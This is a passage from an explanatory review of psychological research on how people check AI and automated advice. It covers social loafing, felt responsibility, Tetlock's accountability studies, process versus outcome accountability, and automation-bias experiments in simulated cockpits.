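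The two causes of loafing affect the decision to check advice in different ways. Anonymity lowers a person's stake in being right, and a capable partner makes the person expect their own work to improve accuracy less.

### How far a machine resembles a co-worker

Unlike the people shouting in a group, a recruiter who works with an AI system may be the only person whose name is on the shortlist, so her manager knows whom to blame for it. But he sees only the list, so he can't tell how much effort she put in, or even whether she read the applications.

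The system is more like the capable partner at the air pump. If it is usually right, her own work seems unnecessary. It also finishes before she starts, so she can see that a usable shortlist already exists, whereas people in most loafing experiments contribute without knowing what the group will achieve.

In the air-pump experiment, people also worked less when a capable partner left the pumping to them, apparently because they did not want to be taken advantage of. This motive probably matters less with machines. Few people would feel exploited by a ranking program, although they might resent an employer who expects them to correct the program's mistakes.

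Unlike an AI system, a colleague can apologise for a mistake or lose their job over it. If people share blame only with those who can bear it, AI advice should leave their sense of responsibility intact.

### Feeling less responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten videos of flights in which the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

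People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The AI could therefore remove most of the options without a detectable loss of felt responsibility, as long as it left at least two. This is encouraging for ordinary AI advice, which leaves the person free to do something else.

It is hard to interpret why the single-action group felt less responsible. No choice could have prevented the last crash, so participants with several actions had no more power over it than those with one. Participants with several actions may have felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice. They had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, and their ratings may partly reflect those crashes. The single-action group did not clearly shift responsibility to anyone else. All groups held the AI's developer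 about equally responsible. According to the abstract, the responsibility attributed to the AI itself did not change, but the results include a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

The single-action group also decided faster, but this does not show that they put in less effort. People need less time to click the only available button than to compare two, however hard they are trying, and Faas and colleagues did not measure effort.

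In a smaller study, *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked people to imagine going to a shop to buy a particular phone. Either a shop assistant or a website with an algorithm recommended a different model, and the customer took the advice and later regretted it. Participants rated their responsibility for the choice on a ten-point scale, with an average of 8.4 after the assistant's advice and 6.6 after the website's. When they imagined the same purchase a year later, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4.

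Only the second of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.04, against 0.09 for the first). The researchers recruited 85 people but dropped more than half for reasons such as contradictory answers or taking too long, which left 38. They found no difference in regret, guilt or disappointment, although they had expected one in each. The result is weak evidence, and it concerns an imagined purchase. The study also didn't include a customer who chose the wrong phone without advice, so it can't show whether advice itself makes people feel less responsible.

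People are more willing to hand a decision over completely to an AI than to another person. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net for one child, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first study, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to a person. In the second, which used larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

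Participants in the second study also rated their responsibility on a five-point scale. People who delegated gave ratings 0.76 points lower on average than people who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. This correlation does not show that delegating made people feel less responsible, because those who cared less about the decision from the start may have been more willing to delegate it.

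Hüholt and Szech also randomly varied the burden of responsibility by making the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30% and lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%. The rise fits the idea that people use an AI to relieve themselves of a burden. However, some participants may have delegated to avoid effort, because only those in the real version had to choose a charity if they kept the decision.

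The reasons people gave in the first study suggest otherwise. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would decide better and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 1 gave the first reason and 12 gave the second. But people may prefer to give the more flattering reason. In the second study, participants with an AI delegate rated AI as more capable when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 versus 2.63 out of 5). Hüholt and Szech suggest that these participants adjusted their opinion to justify delegating.

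Handing a decision to an AI goes further than taking its advice. The recruiter who receives a ranking still has to decide whether to approve it. The donation study is therefore better evidence of why people might want an AI to take responsibility than of how responsible they feel after accepting its advice.

### Taking a larger share of the responsibility

Other experiments found that people hold themselves more responsible when they work with an AI than with a colleague. In four studies by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, a total of about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team was either two people or a person and an AI. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member had caused it.

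Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Some imagined being on the team, while others judged an employee from outside. Higher scores mean more responsibility for the participant or the employee, respectively.

| | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility, study 1 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Own responsibility, study 3 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Own responsibility, study 4 | 45.3 | 55.6 |
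| Employee's responsibility, study 2 (minor error) | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Employee's responsibility, study 4 | 55.1 | 64.1 |

The difference went in the same direction in every comparison, though it was small in the first study. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to people thinking that an AI only does what others programmed it to do, so the human must have made the real choices. In the second study, participants did see the human as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, so other beliefs about AI could explain the difference. They did not preregister the studies, and no participant processed a loan.

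The results seem to contradict the phone study because the two measured responsibility differently. A slider between oneself and a partner measures a share of responsibility, while a rating of oneself measures an amount. Suppose someone would rate both themselves and a colleague 8 out of 10 for a joint mistake, which makes their share half. With an AI as the partner, they might rate themselves 6 and the AI 4. They would feel less responsible than before, but their share would rise to 60%. The amount probably matters more for effort, since people are unlikely to work harder just because their partner deserves less of the blame.

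Neither comparison includes a person who works alone. In all three studies of participants' own responsibility, those paired with a colleague assigned themselves slightly less than half. Someone deciding alone has nobody to share the blame with and might feel more responsible than either group, so working with an AI may still reduce felt responsibility, even if it does so less than working with a colleague. However, Kirchkamp and Strobel found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams of people and machines in a 2019 experiment cited by Hüholt and Szech.

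### What deciders feel and what observers assign

In their fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked deciders and observers to rate responsibility for the same mistake. When the partner was an AI, deciders gave themselves 56 points and observers gave the employee 64. When the partner was a colleague, the ratings were 45 and 55. Deciders thus accepted 8 to 10 points less responsibility than observers assigned, and both groups' ratings were 9 to 11 points higher with an AI partner than with a colleague.

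This matches earlier research by Dong and Bocian, which Hüholt and Szech summarise. When people judged wrongdoing by a human and an AI together, they held the AI more responsible if they were the human involved than if someone else was. A recruiter may therefore feel that the AI shares the blame for a bad shortlist, while her colleagues blame her.

Observers are sometimes more lenient. In a 2021 experiment that Hüholt and Szech also cite, people punished decision-makers who had delegated a task to a machine less for a bad outcome than those who had delegated it to a person. Observers may be more lenient when the machine did the whole task than when a person worked on it too.

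A decision-maker's own sense of responsibility can motivate her directly, while observers' judgements can do so only through felt accountability, if she anticipates them. Evidence that the public would blame the recruiter does not show that she feels responsible when she sees the AI's ranking.

### When feeling less responsible is accurate

A person who feels that a decision was mostly the machine's may be right. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a way of calculating a person's causal share in decisions made with a machine, which they call the responsibility quantification or ResQu model. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If X is the person's decision, its entropy in bits is:

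H(X) = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x)

If the recruiter approves half of the applicants, an outsider who knows nothing else about an application faces one bit of uncertainty about her decision. Let Y be the machine's recommendation. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows Y. Her causal share is the proportion that remains:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Her share is 0 if she always follows the machine, because her decision can then be predicted from its recommendation, and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations. Suppose that she and the machine each approve half of the applicants, and that she agrees with it 90% of the time, whether it recommends approval or rejection. Then H(X|Y) = −0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, so her share is 47%. If she agrees 99% of the time, her share falls to 8%.

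The share does not measure effort or quality. A recruiter who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. A recruiter who reads every application and independently reaches the machine's conclusions has a share close to zero, because her work adds no information beyond the machine's recommendation.

Douer and Meyer compared the model with the behaviour of 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed a machine's independent verdict. Half of the students had an easier version of the task, and each student worked with both a more accurate and a less accurate machine. The model predicted the students' causal share, assuming they made the best possible use of all the information.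 Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accuracy of the person alone | Accuracy of the machine | Predicted share | Actual share | Self-rated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The first column gives the accuracies implied by the task's difficulty. Students' ratings broadly followed their actual contributions. Those with the hard task and the better machine gave the lowest ratings and contributed least. Even so, they contributed far more than they should have, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. If a manager had made them feel more responsible, they might have overruled the machine more often and made more mistakes.

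A person's share of responsibility also depends on whether the machine is set up for the same priorities as theirs. Douer and Meyer consider a machine that is equally good at telling defective items from good ones, but set so cautiously that it also flags 65% of the good ones. For a person with the hard task, the model predicts a share of 73% instead of 12%. A recruiter with a highly capable system may still have a lot to contribute if its designers were trying to avoid a different kind of mistake than she is.

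Causal share is only one meaning of responsibility. Douer and Meyer distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties that someone has to perform and answer for. A recruiter who almost always follows the system has a small causal share, but it is still her job to approve the shortlist. Her small share may be a sign that the employer has given her a duty she can't usefully perform.

The students' belief in the machine's ability explained their self-rated contribution better than their actual share did. Someone who thinks a machine is excellent will feel that they contribute little and will also see less point in checking its advice. Low felt responsibility and low effort would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

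### Responsibility and wrong advice

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied responsibility and reliance in one experiment. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw an explanation of how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

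On average, participants abandoned 1.0 correct answers for wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following right advice. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI followed more wrong advice, with a standardised coefficient of 0.33 after adjusting for trust in the AI's competence and other factors. The corresponding coefficient for following right advice was 0.13 and not significant.

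Matschak and colleagues interpret this as a kind of loafing. People who hold the AI responsible have less reason to justify the answer to themselves or others, so they examine the advice less carefully. But the researchers did not measure effort, and they asked about responsibility only after the twelve tasks. The items included statements that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation" and that the AI deserved most of the credit. Someone who had changed several answers to match the AI could agree with both simply because they described what happened. Following the advice may therefore have led people to hold the AI responsible, rather than the reverse. Attributed responsibility was also strongly correlated with trust in the AI's competence (0.65), so the two are hard to separate.

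The study also proposes that explanations lead people to hold the AI responsible, because a system that gives reasons looks more like a decision-maker. Participants who found the AI more transparent did hold it more responsible. However, the researchers randomized only who saw explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. The correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible was just 0.10, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200 people. The experiment gives little reason to think that adding explanations will make people feel less responsible.

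None of these studies measured felt responsibility, effort and reliance together:

| Study | Responsibility | Effort | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weldon and Gargano | Shared or sole, set by the experimenters | Inferred from ratings | No adviser |
| Faas and colleagues | Rated | Not measured | Limited by the available actions |
| Beretta and colleagues | Rated | Not measured | Imagined |
| Hüholt and Szech | Rated | Not measured | Choice to delegate |
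| Nyilasy and colleagues | Divided between partners | Not measured | Not measured |
| Douer and Meyer | Self-rated contribution | Not measured | Inferred from decisions |
| Matschak and colleagues | Attributed to the AI | Not measured | Changes of answer |

Kupfer and colleagues recorded how thoroughly people verified an AI's output, but varied responsibility only by telling some of them that they were responsible. A better test would change how responsible people feel without changing how good they think the AI is, confirm that the feeling has changed, and record both what they check and which advice they follow.

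## When having to justify a decision makes people think harder

An employer can't easily make a recruiter feel that a shortlist is hers, but he can tell her she will have to explain it. Whether this makes her think harder depends on what she knows about the person she will answer to and whether she has already made up her mind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied these conditions since the 1980s, mostly in people deciding without machines. In an interview with Beck (2017), he said that accountability almost always influences how people decide, but only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of it make them more self-critical.

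### Three ways to prepare for an audience

Tetlock's social contingency model assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and would rather not think more than necessary. How they respond to accountability then depends on their situation.

When people who must justify a decision know their audience's views and have not yet taken a position, the easiest course is to adopt those views. Tetlock calls this the *acceptability heuristic*. A recruiter whose manager favours graduates of a certain university can put them at the top of her list without the work of comparing applicants. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, cite research in which negotiators who expected to justify the result to the group they represented had more trouble reaching a compromise than others did. This was probably because they knew that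 their group favoured toughness and would see concessions as weakness.

People who don't know the audience's views can't take this shortcut. They may instead try to anticipate a critic's objections, and so weigh more considerations before they settle on a position. Tetlock calls this *preemptive self-criticism*, and he tested its effects in a 1983 experiment on first impressions. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they learn first, which psychologists call the primacy effect. For example, a recruiter may think better of an applicant if she reads about his excellent degree before his two dismissals than if she reads about the dismissals first. The primacy effect was weaker among participants who expected to justify their views, because they paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise their first impressions when later evidence contradicted them.

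People who have already committed to a position don't want to seem unwilling to stand by it, so they spend most of their effort finding reasons why they were right. Tetlock calls this *defensive bolstering*. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Defensive bolstering can take a lot of thought, but the person is no longer testing the decision.

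### One experiment on all three responses

Tetlock and colleagues looked for the three responses in a single experiment that asked 325 participants about affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants were told only that their answers would be confidential. The others also expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about their partner's views, while the rest expected a liberal or a conservative.

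Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and others did so afterwards. Scorers rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One who thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. To score 5, a participant had to relate such considerations to each other, for example by supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt.

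| Person they expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Attitudes also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers being more liberal.

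Participants thought in the most complex way when they faced a partner with unknown views and wrote down their thoughts before giving their ratings. Even they averaged only about 2 for complexity, so many still wrote fairly one-sided comments. The effect reversed among participants who gave their ratings first, as those who expected to justify themselves had simpler thoughts than those who didn't. Committing to a rating did not by itself simplify people's thinking, since participants who answered to nobody scored about the same in either order.

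Participants who knew their partner's views also shifted their own attitudes towards them, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to conform almost automatically. When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts participants had listed, the shift became smaller but did not disappear. They concluded that participants had tried to see the issue from the partner's side. Adopting an audience's view can therefore take some effort, contrary to the model's original assumption.

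Written thoughts are an indirect measure of effort, because someone may think for a long time and still write one sentence. But participants were told that their thoughts were confidential and that their partner would see only the ratings, so they had little reason to make their thoughts look more balanced than they were.

### What makes accountability useful

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research to establish when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. According to Hall and colleagues' summary of the review, accountability usually improves judgement if people learn before deciding that they will be held accountable and do not know what their audience prefers.

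Timing matters because once a recruiter has submitted her shortlist, she can change only her explanation of it. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Felt Accountability*, warn that people who unexpectedly have to account for a decision tend to rationalise it, and may even lie. But advance notice is not enough. In the experiment on political attitudes, the participants who gave their ratings first knew they would have to justify them, and still defended themselves. A recruiter who clicks "approve" and then fills in a box marked "reasons" is in much the same position, even if she knew the box was coming.

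When a reviewer doesn't know her manager's views, she has to prepare for different objections. If she knows that he admires the AI system, she can please him by accepting its ranking, and if she knows that he distrusts it, by changing a few names. She can do either without opening an application. If she doesn't know what he thinks, she may have to explain why she trusted the system in one case or overruled it in another.

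Outside the laboratory, people often know what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information.

Having to justify a decision is more likely to make people think harder if their audience cares about accuracy and can recognise good reasoning. If the audience rewards entertaining explanations instead, people have reason to work on being entertaining. Schillemans and colleagues add that people need to regard the audience as legitimate and expert. A recruiter who thinks her manager knows nothing about hiring may give him a plausible story instead of making a careful decision. Schillemans and colleagues surveyed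 498 heads of public agencies in seven countries about how accountable they felt to central government. How accountable they felt was more closely related to how government departments dealt with the agencies in practice than to the agencies' formal status. The survey can't establish cause, but it suggests that a written policy may matter less than a manager who regularly asks questions.

Having to give reasons also affects people differently from having more at stake. Tetlock and colleagues report that when people predicted others' behaviour, making the task more important increased their overconfidence, while making them accountable reduced it. Under the checking rule, a higher stake multiplies the benefit someone expects from a check. Thinking of objections can change the expected benefit itself, by making the person realise the advice might be wrong. This could help where money did little,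 as when people confidently accepted an AI's wrong answers about films. However, those experiments did not ask anyone for reasons.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

In their review, Lerner and Tetlock also favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. Someone who has to explain how she reached a decision has a reason to examine her method. Answering only for the result doesn't teach her how to get it right, and she may be blamed for bad luck.

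Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability directly in 1996. Potter (1998) describes the design in *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality*. Participants read background information about a person and estimated the probability that the person held a particular attitude. Only some of the information helped to predict the attitude. The process group expected an interview about how and why they had used the information. The outcome group expected to learn how accurate they were, with prizes for the top five. The remaining participants were told that their answers would be anonymous.

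*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability produced better-calibrated estimates, meaning that the probabilities people gave more closely matched how often they were right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability makes people anxious without guiding them, whereas process accountability reassures them that a defensible method will protect them. In other experiments, process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and put less additional money into failing projects.

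Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to most workplaces. In the typical experiment, participants under process accountability did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, while those under outcome accountability usually knew the standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model. The advantage of process accountability may therefore come from uncertainty about the audience rather than from the focus on process. Organisations usually write their procedures down, so an employee who has to show that she followed one can do so even if it is a poor procedure, and she has an excuse if the result is bad.

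The process groups may also have felt more respected, because interviewing people about their reasoning implies that it is worth hearing, and offering them a prize for accuracy does not. Even small changes of wording could matter, such as replacing the order "you will be required to explain" with the request "we ask that you explain."

The best form of accountability also depends on the task. Patil and colleagues cite a 2011 study by de Langhe and others, who found that outcome accountability reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that people had to judge as a whole. The recruiter faces an analytical task if she can score each of an applicant's qualifications separately and add up the scores. She has to judge the applicant as a whole if, for example, long experience counts only when it is in the right industry. Having to explain a judgement step by step could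 lead people to use a method that suits only the analytical task.

Participants in Potter's study read about a parking problem with no single correct answer, listed as many solutions as they could and chose the best. Those under process accountability, who had to justify in writing how they had generated their solutions, chose worse ones than those who had to justify the solutions themselves or nothing at all. Contrary to the research on loafing, people who shared responsibility also produced more good solutions than those with sole responsibility. None of Potter's predictions held, and the study was a master's thesis, so the surprising results need replication. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, process accountability had no effect on either.

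A meta-analysis combining many experiments would help settle how large the benefit is. Patil and colleagues mentioned in 2014 that Vieider and Tetlock were working on one, but a 2017 paper that Tetlock co-wrote still listed a meta-analysis as in preparation.

### Ten months of forecasting

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test of the two kinds of accountability described here. Most earlier experiments had lasted a single session, so participants could not learn from their results. Chang and colleagues ran their experiment during a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants estimated the probabilities of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137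 questions and update their forecasts until each question closed.

All participants in the main experiment first received 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- *Process accountability:* they received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of it came from behaviour such as updating forecasts and citing sources, and the other half from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning.
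- *Outcome accountability:* they received a score for accuracy whenever a question closed.
- *Hybrid accountability:* they received both scores, which counted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the possible answers:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the answer that turned out to be correct and 0 for the others. Someone who gave a 75% chance to an event that then happened would score (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. For a question with two answers, a perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

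Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored these averages. Outcome accountability produced the best mean score, at 0.277, followed by hybrid accountability at 0.297 and process accountability at 0.330. The gap between outcome and process accountability was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among individual forecasters, it was barely significant on the Brier score and not significant on another measure of error. Individuals in these two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones.

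Chang and colleagues suggest that people held accountable for outcomes felt freer to try new approaches and keep those that worked. In every group, people who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, so the guidelines were sound. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. The incentive may have led people to display good practice more than it improved their thinking. Or the outcome group may have learned more, because it received accuracy scores throughout the tournament, while the process group did not get detailed scores until the end.

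The forecasters' written comments suggest that a justification can be more persuasive without containing better information. When other forecasters read comments from the process group, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for comments from the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy by similar amounts whichever group had written the comment. Having to defend their reasoning made people more persuasive, which helped to spread useful information.

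A separate comparison in the same tournament seems to show a larger benefit from having any accountability. The average forecasts of people without accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for people with outcome accountability. However, Chang and colleagues caution that the groups were not well matched, because the group without accountability also received no training or feedback. Feedback might explain the difference, but training is unlikely to, because forecasters with outcome accountability did equally well without it.

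Forecasting is unusually well suited to outcome accountability because every question has a definite answer, and forecasters learn many of those answers within a few months. A recruiter may wait a year to find out whether someone was a good hire, and she never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done. Because she can learn far less from outcomes, the case for examining how she makes decisions is stronger than it was for the forecasters.

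### Harm from accountability

Careful thought can make a decision worse if people apply it to the wrong things. Someone preparing for every possible question may feel obliged to use all the available information, including details irrelevant to the decision. Hall and colleagues cite research that linked accountability with increased age stereotyping and with flawed performance evaluations. For example, a recruiter searching a file for something to say about an applicant may use the applicant's age just because the file includes it.

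People may also choose whatever they can most easily defend. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people who had to justify their procedures were susceptible to the decoy effect. Suppose the recruiter is torn between an applicant with more experience and one with better qualifications. She then sees a third, who has slightly less experience than the first and worse qualifications than either. The third applicant isn't worth hiring, and seeing them doesn't help her judge which of the first two is better. But she can now argue that the first applicant is clearly better than another candidate, and this may lead her to choose the first.

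Accountability can also be unpleasant. In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings on a seven-point scale. Those who expected to justify their opinions felt more nervous than those who did not (4.30 against 3.11) and more uncomfortable with the experiment (4.26 against 3.15). They also had more fun (3.93 against 3.15), so some of the tension may reflect greater involvement. These participants expected only a single conversation with a stranger, but Hall and colleagues cite workplace studies that linked accountability with both job satisfaction and job tension, and found that it made the effects of abusive supervision worse. Some psychologists think too much stress makes thinking more rigid. If they are right, stricter accountability could reduce the open-mindedness it was meant to produce.

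### "I followed the system"

AI advice gives people a new way to defend their decisions. Suppose a recruiter's manager chose the AI system and rarely questions shortlists that agree with it, but always asks for reasons when one differs. The recruiter knows the manager's views, so she can satisfy him by accepting the system's ranking.

An invented example shows how strongly this could influence her. She has to accept or reject the system's recommendation on one applicant, and she will be right to reject it whenever it is wrong. If she follows wrong advice, she will suffer 2 units of blame. If she overrules right advice, she will suffer 10. With p as the chance that the advice is wrong, the blame she can expect is:

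accept: 2p

overrule: 10(1 − p)

Overruling the system brings less blame only if p is greater than 10/12, so she has to be more than 83% sure that the system is wrong. If the two mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. Making her more accountable in general would not help, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two amounts of blame. Doubling both would leave it at 83%.

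A written procedure could have the same effect. If company policy tells a recruiter to consult the system, "I followed the system" is a complete answer to a manager who asks only whether she followed the policy. If she were judged only on outcomes, that excuse would not help her, although she might still follow the system because she expects it to be right. If her manager distrusted AI, the easy defence would be that she had relied on her own judgement. She would then accept less advice, but would not necessarily think harder.

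The defence becomes harder to use if the manager also asks about the recommendations she accepted and what in the application convinced her. If she has not read the application, she may have no answer, unless the system displayed an explanation she can repeat.

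## Experiments on accountability with machine advice

Most research on accountability concerns people who decide without a machine's help. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA began to study accountability in simulated cockpits, because pilots were handing more of their work to computers. Later experiments covered hiring, property valuation and image labelling.

### Errors with an automated monitor

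In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much people overlook when a machine is also monitoring. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any announcement by glancing at another part of the screen.

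The session included 100 events. The monitor failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without one. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

Participants thought the monitor made some mistakes. On average, they guessed that 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. But they were taking part for course credit, so under the checking rule they had very little at stake, and even a glance may have seemed like too much effort.

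Both groups reported equal effort. The questions were about whether students had tried to improve their steering and respond faster to events, and a student can try hard to respond quickly to announcements while hardly looking at the gauges.

The monitor still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who didn't. On the twelve events where it failed, students with the monitor got fewer than six right, while those without it got nearly all of them right. Students with the monitor therefore needed to keep using it and check the gauges as well.

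Students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). However, these figures come from only 39 students, who answered the question after the task. As in Matschak and colleagues' study of car prices, they may have been describing what they had done rather than what had caused it.

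Skitka also tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, a pilot operated the controls while a co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. A co-pilot can catch what the pilot misses, but each can also leave the watching to the other. Working in a pair also didn't require either person to justify anything.

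Telling students that they could or must verify the monitor's instructions made no detectable difference either, nor did showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for students told that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could. The training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to check for an event that the monitor doesn't announce.

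### Making people answer for their performance

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability in a flight simulation. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, participants checked the machine more and showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, adds that both omission and commission errors fell. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that accountability makes people check more and therefore decide better. Participants knew before they started that they would be held accountable, and accountability tends to help people who decide without machines when they know about it in advance.

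What people have to answer for probably matters. Both demands gave participants a reason to watch for events that the machine might miss or get wrong. Someone who had to answer only for steering would have had no such reason and might have watched less.

The researchers also found it difficult to vary accountability. Kupfer and colleagues note that participants expect experimenters to evaluate them, partly because the instructions encourage them to take the task seriously. A group meant to be unaccountable may therefore feel accountable anyway, and comparing other groups with it would then understate the effect of accountability.

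Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both accountability and the reliability of a decision aid. Fifty-two students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. The checking rule would predict this result, because checking helps more when the advice is wrong 40% of the time than when it is wrong 20%. But splitting 52 students across four combinations of aid and accountability would leave only about 13 in each, so the difference could have disappeared by chance.

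Wilkins points out that in earlier experiments the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room. People comply more readily when someone in authority is present, so a recruiter whose manager looks at her shortlist a week later may respond differently.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Unlike in the 2000 experiment, making participants accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then compared pilots by whether they said they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they worked with the automation. Those who did were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors.

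Two earlier abstracts from the same group describe similar results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable. These abstracts probably describe some of the same participants as the later articles, so they add little independent evidence.

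The finding about felt accountability is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned which pilots would be held accountable but could not control which pilots felt accountable. Pilots who take pride in their work may both feel accountable and check their instruments, even if the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Pilots who had checked everything may also have found it easier to say afterwards that they had felt accountable.

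An invented example shows how large a misleading difference could be. Suppose that half of all pilots are careful. Careful pilots check 80% of the computer's instructions and the others check 40%, whether or not they feel accountable. Suppose also that 90% of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, compared with 30% of the others. Pilots who say they feel accountable will then check 70% of instructions on average and the rest will check 45%, a difference of 25 percentage points that the feeling did not cause.

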